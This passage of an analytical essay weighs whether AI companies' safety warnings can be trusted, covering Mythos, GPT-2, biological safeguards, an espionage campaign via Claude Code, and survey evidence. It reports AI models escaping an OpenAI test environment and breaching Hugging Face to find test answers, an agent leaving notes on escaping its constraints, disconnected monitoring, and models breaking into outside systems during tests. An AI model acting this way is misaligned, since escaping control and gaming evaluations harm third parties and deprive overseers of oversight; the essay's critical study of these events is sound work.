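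That report came too early to measure the effect of Fable 5, and its findings are weak evidence against Anthropic's claim about Mythos. Criminals could not use a model that Anthropic had withheld, so there would probably have been no Mythos attacks even if the model was dangerous. GPT-5.5 is a better test because the public could use it, and no catastrophe followed. This suggests that a wide release with good safeguards might have been safe in April too, as Wiblin now thinks. But he also points out that successful intrusions often stay hidden for a long time.

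The most serious incidents since then involved models run by companies that had promised to be careful, whereas in April Anthropic had stressed the risk of powerful models reaching people who would not use them safely. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had escaped from a test at OpenAI, and Anthropic's own models broke into other organisations' systems during its cybersecurity tests.

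### Which parts held

| What Anthropic said in April and May | Later evidence |
|---|---|
| Mythos is far better at exploiting flaws | Held |
| It has found thousands of serious flaws | Probably true; outside reviewers have confirmed more than 1,000 |
| It is far better at finding flaws | Unclear, because spending rose too |
| Similar models will be widely available in 6–12 months | Held early for models with safeguards |
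| The damage could be severe | Largely untested |

On 22 May, Cheng and colleagues made the forecast in the fourth row. Anthropic fulfilled it within three weeks by releasing Fable 5, and by December the Institute was reporting much stronger results for two OpenAI models. If "widely available" means available without safeguards, the forecast remains open until May 2027.

The claim that Mythos could exploit flaws had the strongest evidence behind it, so a reader who dismissed the whole announcement as marketing would have been most wrong about that. Suspicion of Anthropic's motive was useful in judging how much better Mythos was at finding flaws, because the company had chosen the examples and outsiders had no good way to compare its model with cheaper ones. Anyone who believed the whole announcement would probably have overestimated that advantage.

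Some of the worst exaggeration came from people with nothing to sell. In a video made soon after the launch, Wiblin said Mythos could break into almost any computer on Earth. Anthropic had not made that claim, and he later withdrew it, partly because nobody had shown that the model could break into a fully updated iPhone.

The commercial motive also gives reason to doubt only part of the warning. Anthropic profits if customers believe that Mythos is better than its rivals, so that claim deserves the most doubt. The danger to everyone else depends on what attackers can do with any model they can get. If Fort is right that widely available models can also find serious flaws, Mythos was less special, and the world's software was in more danger, than Anthropic suggested.

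## How have other company warnings turned out?

The warning about Mythos was fairly easy to check because hacking ability has standard tests. Companies have also warned about fake news, biological weapons and foreign spies, but outsiders have much less evidence for judging those warnings. Companies usually warn of a danger before an incident, but in July 2026 OpenAI explained the danger only after its models had attacked another company.

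### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a piece of text for about a page. It sometimes described fires burning under water, and only about half of its attempts were reasonable even on familiar topics. OpenAI still withheld the full model and released a much smaller version.

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the misuses the company could imagine: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords). It gave no dates or probabilities. OpenAI withheld the model but wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It expected that other researchers could reproduce its results, so it hoped only to gain time for a discussion. Three of the post's seven authors, including Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, later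 helped found Anthropic.

OpenAI had no product to sell at the time, but it needed money and staff. The post ended by inviting people to apply for jobs, and within six months OpenAI had created a for-profit arm and received a $1 billion investment from Microsoft. Nolan (2025) recalls in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* that OpenAI let selected news outlets try a demo of the withheld model, and that some critics suspected a publicity stunt. Oren Etzioni, whose own institute had also withheld a language model, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

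OpenAI then released larger versions in May, August and November, and asked outside researchers to study the danger in the meantime. Companies rarely do this after a warning. In August OpenAI reported on an experiment at Cornell University in which 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had first picked out the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would. More than five other groups had by then told OpenAI that they had replicated the model.

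When OpenAI released the full version of GPT-2 in November, it reported that readers gave the model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10. The next largest version had scored 6.72, so the final increase in size added little. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company thought was too low to rely on. But OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

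OpenAI was right about what GPT-2 could do, but the harm it warned about didn't follow. The absence of harm proved little while OpenAI was withholding the full model, but anyone has been able to download it since November 2019. Perhaps propagandists could already hire writers cheaply, and the model didn't save them much work because someone had to sort through its output.

#### A precaution or a false prediction?

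In *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), OpenAI's chief executive calls the concern about GPT-2 "a misplaced worry" in retrospect. He adds that it taught the company *iterative deployment*, releasing models in steps and learning from how people use them. Altman has an interest in this view too, since needless caution in the past supports the case for releasing models quickly now.

Miles Brundage, who worked on the GPT-2 release and later led OpenAI's policy research, had objected when the company made a similar point in 2025. He said that OpenAI had released GPT-2 incrementally and shared what it learned at each step, and that many security experts had thanked it. He feared that the company was setting a standard that would require "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before people could act. Brundage was defending his own work, but the record supports his description of the release.

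The two men are partly answering different questions. A prediction that GPT-2 would cause a wave of fraud would have been false, but a precaution is a mistake only if its drawbacks were too great for the danger as it looked at the time. If OpenAI took ten precautions, each against what it thought was a 10% chance of serious harm (an invented figure), about nine should look unnecessary afterwards, and that would show that its estimates were good. Holding back a research model for nine months also had fairly minor drawbacks.

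A weakness of this defence is that OpenAI never said how likely it thought the harm was, so nobody can tell whether it estimated the danger well. A company that gives no probabilities can call any warning a precaution if the harm doesn't happen.

Looking back on the episode, Clark said that well-founded forecasts of harm will come true at some point, but that "we have a poor record" of judging when, on what scale and how severely (quoted in Willison, 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*). He called this a big problem for anyone who uses imagined future risks to justify policy today. Clark works for a company that asks for such policies, so his admission deserves some weight. OpenAI was right about the risk of phishing, but the criminals who went on to write deceptive emails with AI, as described in the CSIS report on AI and cybercrime, used much better models than GPT-2.

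### Biological weapons

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3. They were meant to stop people from using the model to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and to stop thieves from copying its weights. Anthropic did not say that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need them, but explained that its safety framework let it "deploy a model under a higher standard than we are sure is needed". In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company wrote that its previous model had not needed the protections but that models in the near future might.

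OpenAI made a similar decision in July about ChatGPT agent, a product that can carry out tasks on the internet. It treated the product as having "High" biological capability. Its safety framework defines this as the ability to give a novice meaningful help in creating severe biological harm. OpenAI said in the system card that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the product had this ability. According to Fortune (2025), the safeguards included refusing suspicious requests and flagging others for expert review. AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* records that an outside group, SecureBio, also ran biological tests on the product.

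The companies had mixed interests. "High capability" is a flattering label, but the safeguards cost money and can get in the way of honest biologists. Releasing the models without safeguards would also have made the companies look terrible if someone had then used one in an attack. A company takes little risk by saying that it can't rule out a danger, because the claim is mainly about what it doesn't know.

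There was a real reason for concern. In a post for METR (2026), one of the researchers behind the trial described below recalls that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But the model had only answered questions in writing, and nobody had run a large test of whether a beginner could use such answers to do laboratory work.

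#### What the trials found

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public test. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that together represent making a virus from a known genetic sequence. All could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. The trial ran from June to August 2025, so it tested roughly the generation of models that the two companies were worried about.

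| Outcome | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell culture task, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Only the difference in the last row was statistically significant (*P* = 0.025). People with AI did get further, with higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. Combining all the tasks in one model, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The people with AI thought less of its help at the end than in the second week.

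So few people in either group completed the core tasks that a trial of this size would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn beginners into competent virologists within eight weeks, but it doesn't rule out that the models gave useful help.

AI helped much more with tasks done on computers. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI did far better than novices with only the internet, and sometimes better than experts. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), reports that the novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate across eight sets of tasks. It also suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers.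 Such people are probably the more likely threat, but the companies' public thresholds and most of the trials are about novices.

Evidence on the models of late 2026 is thinner. In November, the AI developer Reflection tested whether its new model gave a novice more help than Kimi K3 did in planning the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says the trial was small, its results were not statistically significant, and nobody tried the plans in a laboratory. The company has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

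The companies' 2025 safeguards probably prevented little harm that year, because the models were not much help with lab work. But the companies had said only that they couldn't rule out the danger, and the trial hasn't ruled it out either. The possible harm is also far worse than spam. If a safeguard costs $50 million and might prevent a $100 billion disaster (invented figures again), it is worth buying if it lowers the chance of the disaster by at least 1 in 2,000.

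But this arithmetic can justify almost any precaution, and can justify keeping it indefinitely. In August 2026 OpenAI was still treating new models as "High" in biology. Those models were much more capable than the 2025 ones, so the label may well be right by now. It would be more informative if OpenAI said which trial result would lead the company to remove the label.

### The espionage report

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic announced that hackers had manipulated Claude Code, its programming tool, into carrying out intrusions for an espionage campaign (*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, 2025). Anthropic had "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. According to SecureWorld's summary, *Anthropic* (2025), Claude did 80–90% of the work, and the hackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks,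 chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

Unlike the two earlier risk claims, this was a claim that harm had already happened. That should be easier to check, but nearly all the evidence was in Anthropic's own records, and the company published little of it.

Security specialists immediately complained about this. They wanted *indicators of compromise*, traces such as an internet address an attacker used or the fingerprint of a malicious file. Other organisations can search their own systems for these traces to find out whether the same people have attacked them. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, told CyberScoop that the report contained none and that the techniques it described were "all off-the-shelf things". A consultant quoted by The Stack rated the report "90% Flex 10% Value".

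The complaint about missing indicators is strong. A company has good reason to withhold a working attack on software that nobody has repaired, as Anthropic did with Mythos. But the address of a server that spies used months ago is much less dangerous to publish, and security companies routinely publish such details. Anthropic may have had an innocent reason for leaving them out, though it could have said what it was. Hackers who use common tools leave few distinctive traces, and Anthropic may have shared what it had privately.

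Beaumont's point about off-the-shelf techniques weakens Anthropic's warning less. Anthropic claimed that an AI system had operated the tools with little supervision, which would be newsworthy even if the tools were ordinary.

The 80–90% figure measures how much labour the hackers saved, not how well Claude could have managed alone. Suppose a campaign takes 100 steps, and people do only 10 of them: choosing the targets, approving each break-in and deciding which files to steal. Claude would have done 90% of the steps, but people would have made nearly all the important decisions. The saved labour still matters to defenders, because a small team could then attack many more targets. Anthropic also reported that Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up, such as passwords that didn't work. Companies don't usually include such failures in advertisements.

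Anthropic had reasons both to publish the report and to withhold it. The report showed customers that Claude was good at hacking and that the company's investigators were good at catching criminals. It also supported Amodei's argument for a tougher policy towards China. But in publishing it, Anthropic admitted that a hostile state had got past its safeguards and used its product against about 30 organisations, some of which might have been customers.

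Yann LeCun saw only a regulatory motive in Anthropic's report that hackers had used its model. He told a US senator who was alarmed by the report that people seeking regulatory capture were manipulating him, and that they were using dubious studies to get open models regulated out of existence. Such a motive would not show that the report was false. The argument also fits this report rather badly, because the hackers had used a closed model. Anthropic might have wanted readers to conclude that an open model would be worse, but a company inventing a story for that purpose would more naturally have said that the hackers used someone else's model.

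A year later, no victim, government or rival security company seems to have published evidence that confirms the details. SC Media's *Anthropic's AI disclosure* qualified its assessment with "If accurate", and the figures still need that qualification. Later events have made the story more plausible. In the British government's tests, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 got about halfway through taking over a simulated company network. But this kind of capability isn't evidence that a model carried out such an attack in 2025, at the scale Anthropic described, on behalf of China.

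### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and had deliberately reduced their safeguards for the test. The models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, where they looked for the test answers. Reuters, quoted in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, dates the start of the escape to 9 July and the attack to 11 July.

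Hugging Face announced on 16 July that its systems had been breached, and five days later OpenAI said its own models were responsible. OpenAI named GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model, and called the event "an unprecedented cyber incident", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI said it was publishing early findings partly to help people judge "what models are now capable of". This is a claim about risk, but it also makes the models look good to potential buyers.

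#### The "marketing stunt" reading

Many people thought the affair was an advertisement. Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, quotes one social media user who called it "basically a marketing pitch for their models", from a company that depends on investors. SAN's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* describes an audience split over whether OpenAI was advertising or confessing.

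Newton called the first view ridiculous. He wrote that OpenAI had lost control of its models, that they had hacked one of its partners, that the company had not noticed for several days, and that law enforcement was involved. He took a milder version seriously, in which OpenAI benefits from a real failure by presenting it as proof of extraordinary capability. But he doubted that any such benefit could outweigh the risk of a model that its maker can't control.

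Newton discloses at the start of the column that his fiancé works at Anthropic. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and may gain when people take AI danger seriously, so Newton is an interested source. That matters little here, because his argument doesn't depend on trusting him. Alderson, in *The first known runaway AI agent*, reaches the same conclusion from the dates alone, since Hugging Face published its account before OpenAI said anything. If the attack had been a stunt, Hugging Face would have had to lie to its own users about a break-in.

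Hugging Face hosts open models, and that interest shows in its account of how it fought the attack. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face later reported that Anthropic's models had refused much of the work, so its staff switched to an open Chinese model. Nvidia and its allies soon used the episode to argue for open models. A reader might want to check Hugging Face's account of its response more carefully, but that account has no bearing on whether the attack took place.

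Some of the publicity was also the kind a company wouldn't want. Newport quotes the *Wall Street Journal*'s phrase "the stuff of cybersecurity nightmares". OpenAI's safety framework requires the company to "halt further development" of a model that reaches the "Critical" level of hacking ability until it has adequate safeguards, and outside experts said the models appeared to have reached that level. By 19 August, OpenAI was slowing work on its most advanced models (Albergotti, 2026, *OpenAI needs to hit pause*).

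#### What the confirmed facts leave open

Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue* notes that METR, an outside evaluator, published an independent report alongside OpenAI's full technical account in August. The victim, OpenAI and METR all describe the same attack, so there is little reasonable doubt that it happened, though people still disagree about what to call it.

Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, argues in WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* that talk of rogue AI deflects some criticism from the company. People at OpenAI chose to switch off safeguards and had told the models to use "complex attack paths". Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluator Apollo Research, disputes that the models simply followed instructions. He told Scientific American that breaking into an outside firm was "definitely on the list of not okay" methods.

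Both describe the same events accurately. OpenAI asked the model to hack, but not to hack Hugging Face. Cools's objection is useful mainly because it adds a motive missing from the marketing theory. A company may prefer a story about a frighteningly clever model to one about careless staff. A story only about the model's cleverness would leave out how OpenAI monitored it. Stephen Casper of the Harvard Kennedy School was struck that OpenAI announced only afterwards that it would monitor an agent's whole sequence of actions instead of judging each step separately.

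### Dangers that companies missed

OpenAI had signs of trouble before July, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports. Reuters had earlier reported that an agent left notes, apparently for later versions of itself, on how to escape OpenAI's internal constraints. One of Reuters' sources said monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests. Reuters could not establish whether any of this was linked to the breach. The public learned about it from journalists and from a report that followed the breach.

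Anthropic, the company that warns most, did no better at noticing problems with its own models. During cybersecurity tests, its models carried out break-ins that the company missed for months and later described to investors. Anthropic warns about exactly this kind of event in its essays and system cards, but it gave no warning at the time because it didn't know the break-ins had happened.

Philip Torr, a computer scientist at Oxford, told Scientific American (2026) that some companies might not have been as forthcoming as OpenAI and Hugging Face. If so, more incidents have occurred than are known. Anthropic's case suggests that this would be true even if every company were honest.

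A company's silence is less reassuring if it may have missed the danger because nobody looked at the records, even if it has a strong motive to raise the alarm. In the earlier example, the company that profits from alarm warns about 90% of dangerous models and 60% of safe ones. Its silence lowered the probability of danger from 30% to about 10%, assuming it knew which models were dangerous. If it instead misses the danger in half of the dangerous models and treats those as safe, then out of 100 models it would stay silent about 7.5 dangerous ones and 28 safe ones. Its silence should then lower the listener's estimate only to about 21%.

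### The four cases together

| Case | What the company said | What outsiders could check | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | People might use it for fake news, impersonation and spam | The model itself, in stages | Its text was convincing, but OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse |
| Biological safeguards, 2025 | Anthropic and OpenAI could not rule out serious danger | Similar models, in a laboratory trial | No significant gain on the core tasks; modest help remains possible |
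| Espionage report, 2025 | Claude did 80–90% of a Chinese hacking campaign | Very little | No public confirmation of the details |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | OpenAI's models had escaped and attacked another company | The victim's account and METR's investigation | The attack happened; people dispute how much to blame the models |

It would be a mistake to calculate a success rate from this table. Only the last row is a clear success, and it is a report of something that had already happened, which is much easier to get right than a forecast. The biological decisions weren't predictions. Anyone calculating a rate would have to decide whether a sensible precaution against something that never happened counts as a success or a failure, and could get almost any answer depending on that choice.

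The four cases are also here because they are famous, so they leave out forgotten warnings and dangers that no company noticed. Even if they were a random sample and two of the warnings had come true, the 95% confidence interval for the share of company warnings that come true would run from about 7% to 93%.

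## Do people without a stake agree?

The companies' record contains too few warnings to score, so it can't show how far to trust them. Another check is whether people who gain nothing from alarm are also alarmed.

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, thinks this check settles the dispute. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026), he considers the theories that companies warn in order to advertise, distract or capture regulators, and calls all of them "clearly false". He gives three reasons:

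1. Experts with no ties to the big companies are just as worried as the companies' staff.
2. The companies' leaders gave "the exact same warnings" before they had companies.
3. As a plot, it would be "incredibly dumb".

### What researchers say in surveys

Alexander's main evidence for his first reason is a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, who had presented papers at big AI conferences. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity or do something similarly bad, such as permanently taking away people's control over their future.

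Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has led this survey four times. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the 2023 round. They wrote to everyone they could reach who had recently published at six leading venues. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the invitation gave the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and respondents received $50.

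Cian O'Donovan and his team at University College London ran a larger survey in 2024, and its result looks like the opposite. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that hardly anyone named extinction as their main worry.

| | Berkeley survey, 2023 | London survey, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| People invited | About 20,000 | 99,516 |
| Answers analysed | 2,778 | 4,260 |
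| Invited people who finished | 14% | 5% |
| Question | What probability do you put on extinction or similar? | What one thing most worries you about AI? |
| Result | Median of 5% or 10%, depending on the wording | 3% named existential risk |

The results are compatible, since a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% and regards AI-written propaganda as a certainty could honestly give both answers. Each team also got a result that suits its work. AI Impacts studies the long-term risks of AI, while O'Donovan's department studies technology in society and wants policymakers to concentrate on harms that already concern the public.

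They also disagree about the London survey's response rate, which AI Impacts puts at 4% and O'Donovan and colleagues at 7.6%. The 7.6% figure counts everyone who started the survey, while the 4% figure counts only the answers the team analysed.

A low response rate matters most if worried people are more eager to answer. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how large that effect can be. Before the event, held at Harvard, the audience's median answer to nearly the same question as Grace's was about 50%. AI Impacts checked for this effect by looking only at respondents who had thought little or not at all about smarter-than-human machines. Their median was still 5%, so worried volunteers did not produce that figure.

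But people without a stake may have barely thought about the subject, which would make them poor guides to it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety. People often cite this lack of exposure in reply to experts who aren't worried, but it applies equally to worried respondents who have read just as little.

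The answers are also unstable. Grace's respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but the date by which they gave a 50% chance that every occupation would be automated was 2116, although the two events are nearly the same. AI Impacts cites another study in which people gave extinction probabilities almost a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events, such as death by lightning. It notes that nobody seems to have repeated that result, and concedes that respondents may have meant something less than literal extinction.

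Alexander's "over half" calls for some caution for the same reason. In 2023, the share of researchers who put the risk at 10% or more was between 38% and 51%, depending on the question. The survey is good evidence that many researchers take the danger seriously, but it isn't a reliable estimate of how large the danger is.

#### Just as worried?

To show that outsiders are "just as" worried as the companies' staff, Alexander would need answers from both groups to the same question. The closest evidence is AI Impacts' 2023 survey, in which the median answer was at least 5% both among respondents in industry and among those in academia. But "industry" covers far more than the few companies that issue the warnings.

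Some evidence suggests that people at those companies worry more. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, and 20 of them called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks. But academics were more sceptical than staff at the leading companies that it would lead to explosive growth. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) mentions an OpenAI employee, Marcus Williams, who reportedly put the chance of extinction within three years at 70% if nobody regulates or slows AI. He volunteered that figure, so it can't be taken to represent his colleagues' views.

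The employees' joint statement of July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,171 signatures. It describes "a real risk" that AI will advance faster than people can understand or control it, but gives no probability, and it asks the US government to support work on ways of slowing down. Many outsiders would agree. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers wanted to slow or stop frontier development.

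So Alexander's first reason holds in a weaker form: plenty of people outside the companies are worried. This refutes the claim that the companies invented the danger, but not the charge that they profit from it, since the bootleggers in Yandle's story made money even though plenty of the Baptists were sincere.

### People who left

Alexander also names Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Yann LeCun. In 2023 Hinton put the chance that AI would destroy humanity at between 10% and 50%, and Bengio began campaigning on the issue. Alexander writes that neither was affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton had worked at Google for a decade and had just resigned. Bengio was a professor in Montreal. He has since founded LawZero, a nonprofit that raises money to build safer AI, so public concern now helps him a little too.

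Former employees provide better evidence of sincerity, because some of them put money at risk. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although he expected that refusing could cost him $2 million in shares. OpenAI later said it would not take back shares that former staff had already earned, but he couldn't have known that when he refused. Coxon left Anthropic about two months before his shares were due to vest, according to Huxiu's *多位AI研究人员警告人工智能可能带来灭绝风险* (2026).

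These are costly signals of the kind described earlier. Someone who thought the danger was imaginary would have signed the form or waited two months. The signals are much stronger evidence that these people believed in the danger than that the danger is real.

Alexander says there are "dozens of others". That number is hard to judge without knowing how many people left the same companies without being worried about AI. An engineer who thinks AI is safe and resigns because she finds the work dull has no reason to tell reporters.

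### What founders said before they had companies

Amodei's record goes back furthest. On 27 October 2013, when he was a biophysicist at Stanford and OpenAI did not yet exist, he took part in a discussion with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for longer than almost anyone.

By July 2017 he worked at OpenAI, and he told the 80,000 Hours podcast that its safety team so far consisted of himself and Paul Christiano. He hoped that AI organisations could cooperate as more of them joined the field. That year he hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI laboratories that would eventually work with an international body like NATO. According to the *New Yorker*, which Alexander quotes, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman kept returning to how the company could raise money and win.

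Hedley's proposal resembles Amodei's September 2026 plan, in which companies agree first and governments follow. Altman's record is shorter, but in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI launched, he too wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

This is strong evidence that the founders didn't make up their fears to sell shares. But Alexander overstates it when he says that the warnings are exactly the same. Nobody in 2013 said that a swarm of agents might take over the internet within 6–12 months. The early statements show that Amodei was sincerely worried in a general way. Even if he believed everything he said in 2013, his company could still exaggerate a particular model's abilities or time an announcement to suit its bankers.

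Holding a view before having a financial stake in it also doesn't make the view accurate. LeCun dismissed the danger for years before he started his own company. Alexander mentions the company's $3 billion value, apparently to explain why LeCun isn't worried. But by the test Alexander applies to Amodei, LeCun is just as sincere, and they can't both be right about the danger.

People who held the belief may also have been more likely to become founders. In 2013 few people expected machines to outthink humans soon. Those who did had the most reason to start an AI company, whether to get rich or to build such machines before someone careless did, and people who found the idea silly went into other work. Many of today's founders would therefore report early fears even if those fears had no basis.

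Sincere warnings aren't always reassuring either. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, writes in *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026) that people who fear AI naturally recoil when they learn that others share their fear but are building AI at full speed anyway.

### Would the plot be foolish?

A plot could make more commercial sense than Alexander allows. Doctorow (2026), in *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products*, argues that the American companies would love to stop fighting one another and be protected from China, and that they may have found a story that would achieve both.

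An executive who cared only about money could have written the request in Amodei's September essay for government help where competition law blocks an agreement among AI companies. Suppose four companies each spend $100 billion a year on computing, mainly because the other three do (the figures are invented). If they all agreed to cut spending by a fifth, each would save $20 billion a year and keep its position relative to the others, but competition law normally forbids such an agreement.

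An executive who cared only about safety could have written it too, since a company that slows down alone may lose. Doctorow's theory also fits poorly with the companies' other actions. Most of their known political money has gone towards weaker rules, and Anthropic played down the danger in its document for investors. The plot's foolishness is too slight to count as evidence, so Alexander's case rests on his other two reasons.

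### Many voices, few sources

In September, Musk said on a podcast that when many people from Anthropic and OpenAI call their models very dangerous, "I think we should believe them" (Legum, 2026, *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*). If that is why Musk agrees, his agreement adds almost nothing to the companies' own testimony.

The same problem affects people who seem more independent. The 2013 discussion between Amodei and MIRI's staff included two other guests. One was Holden Karnofsky, who later led Open Philanthropy, for years the largest funder of AI safety work. He married Amodei's sister Daniela, now Anthropic's president, and later joined Anthropic. The other, Jacob Steinhardt, was then a student and later co-founded Transluce, which now evaluates OpenAI's models.

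Christiano, whom Alexander lists among the independent voices, was half of Amodei's safety team in 2017. METR, the evaluator Amodei recommends, grew out of a nonprofit Christiano founded. Kokotajlo wrote the scenario *AI 2027* with several co-authors, including Alexander.

Many of these people also meet socially. *What I saw around the Curve, 2026* (Pariser, 2026) describes a yearly gathering in Berkeley where a few hundred laboratory executives, safety activists, funders, politicians and journalists spend a weekend together. Pariser felt dread "bordering on panic" beneath the friendliness. Buterin thinks the Bay Area's AI thinkers have come to favour small coalitions over large ones.

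None of this is improper, and small fields usually look like this. But it changes how much their agreement is worth.

The earlier listener, who thinks there is a 30% chance that a model is dangerous, now hears warnings about it from five experts. Suppose each expert would warn about 80% of dangerous models and 40% of safe ones, so that a single warning has a likelihood ratio of 2. These numbers are also invented.

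| How the five reached their view | Likelihood ratio of all five warnings | Her belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Each judged separately | 32 | 93% |
| Even odds that they judged separately or all followed one source | 2.7 | 54% |
| All followed one source | 2 | 46% |

The middle row is close to the bottom one. Five experts who judge separately would all be wrong about a safe model only about 1% of the time, but five who rely on the same source would all be wrong 40% of the time. Even the possibility of copying therefore removes most of the value of their agreement. If five more experts agreed, the evidence would be slightly weaker, with a ratio of 2.3 for all ten, because ten people who judge separately are rarely unanimous even about a real danger.

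The experts Grace surveyed gave widely different probabilities, which suggests that many of them were thinking for themselves. Even when experts share a source, the source may be good. If five people are worried because they have all read METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, the listener should read the investigation rather than count the people.

The views of people with fewer ties to AI are more helpful. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records of predicting events in many fields, how likely it is that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives a median of 62% for the experts and 70% for the superforecasters. The superforecasters, who have less connection to AI, were if anything more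 worried.

People who work in national security also don't depend on AI companies for their careers. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, reports a survey in which a majority of them put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on this risk, supported the survey.

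#### From a general danger to a particular model

Even independent agreement about AI's risks over the coming decades would do little to confirm what a company says about a model it has just released. Altman signed the 2023 statement on extinction and still described Anthropic's warning about Mythos as marketing, and those positions are consistent whatever his motives.

If the superforecasters thought the risk was the same every year, their 70% by 2050 would mean about 5% a year. They may well think the risk is higher in some years than in others, but their figure doesn't support Amodei's claim that hundreds of billions of dollars of damage could be less than a year away. Christiano's view is closer to Amodei's. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near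 term". But Christiano is an old colleague of Amodei's, so his opinion is less independent than it seems.

### Disagreement on the merits

Some researchers reject the alarm without accusing anyone of anything. O’Donovan and colleagues borrow the phrase "normal technology" from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In Narayanan and Kapoor's view, AI may matter as much as electricity did, but its effects will take decades to spread, because hospitals, banks and ministries change slowly whatever a model can do in a laboratory. People will have time to adapt and to keep control. (The two have also published a book called *AI Snake Oil*, so their reputations depend somewhat on scepticism.)

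Good evidence supports part of this argument. CSIS looked at real attacks this year and found that criminals were using AI for much less than the best models could do. The argument is weaker for runaway agents, because the ones that attacked Hugging Face in July didn't need a bank or a ministry to adopt them first.

Whether Narayanan and Kapoor or Amodei is right about the next few years therefore depends largely on how well ordinary defences would contain such agents. A poll of AI researchers, most of whom are not security engineers, can't settle that.

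### How independent are the evaluators?

Evaluators could answer part of this question if companies let them see enough and report what they find. Legum complained in September that it was unclear what Amodei's "employee-like access" would mean in practice. Two announcements have since made that clearer.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic said it had given six METR staff this kind of access. The company cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published that November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

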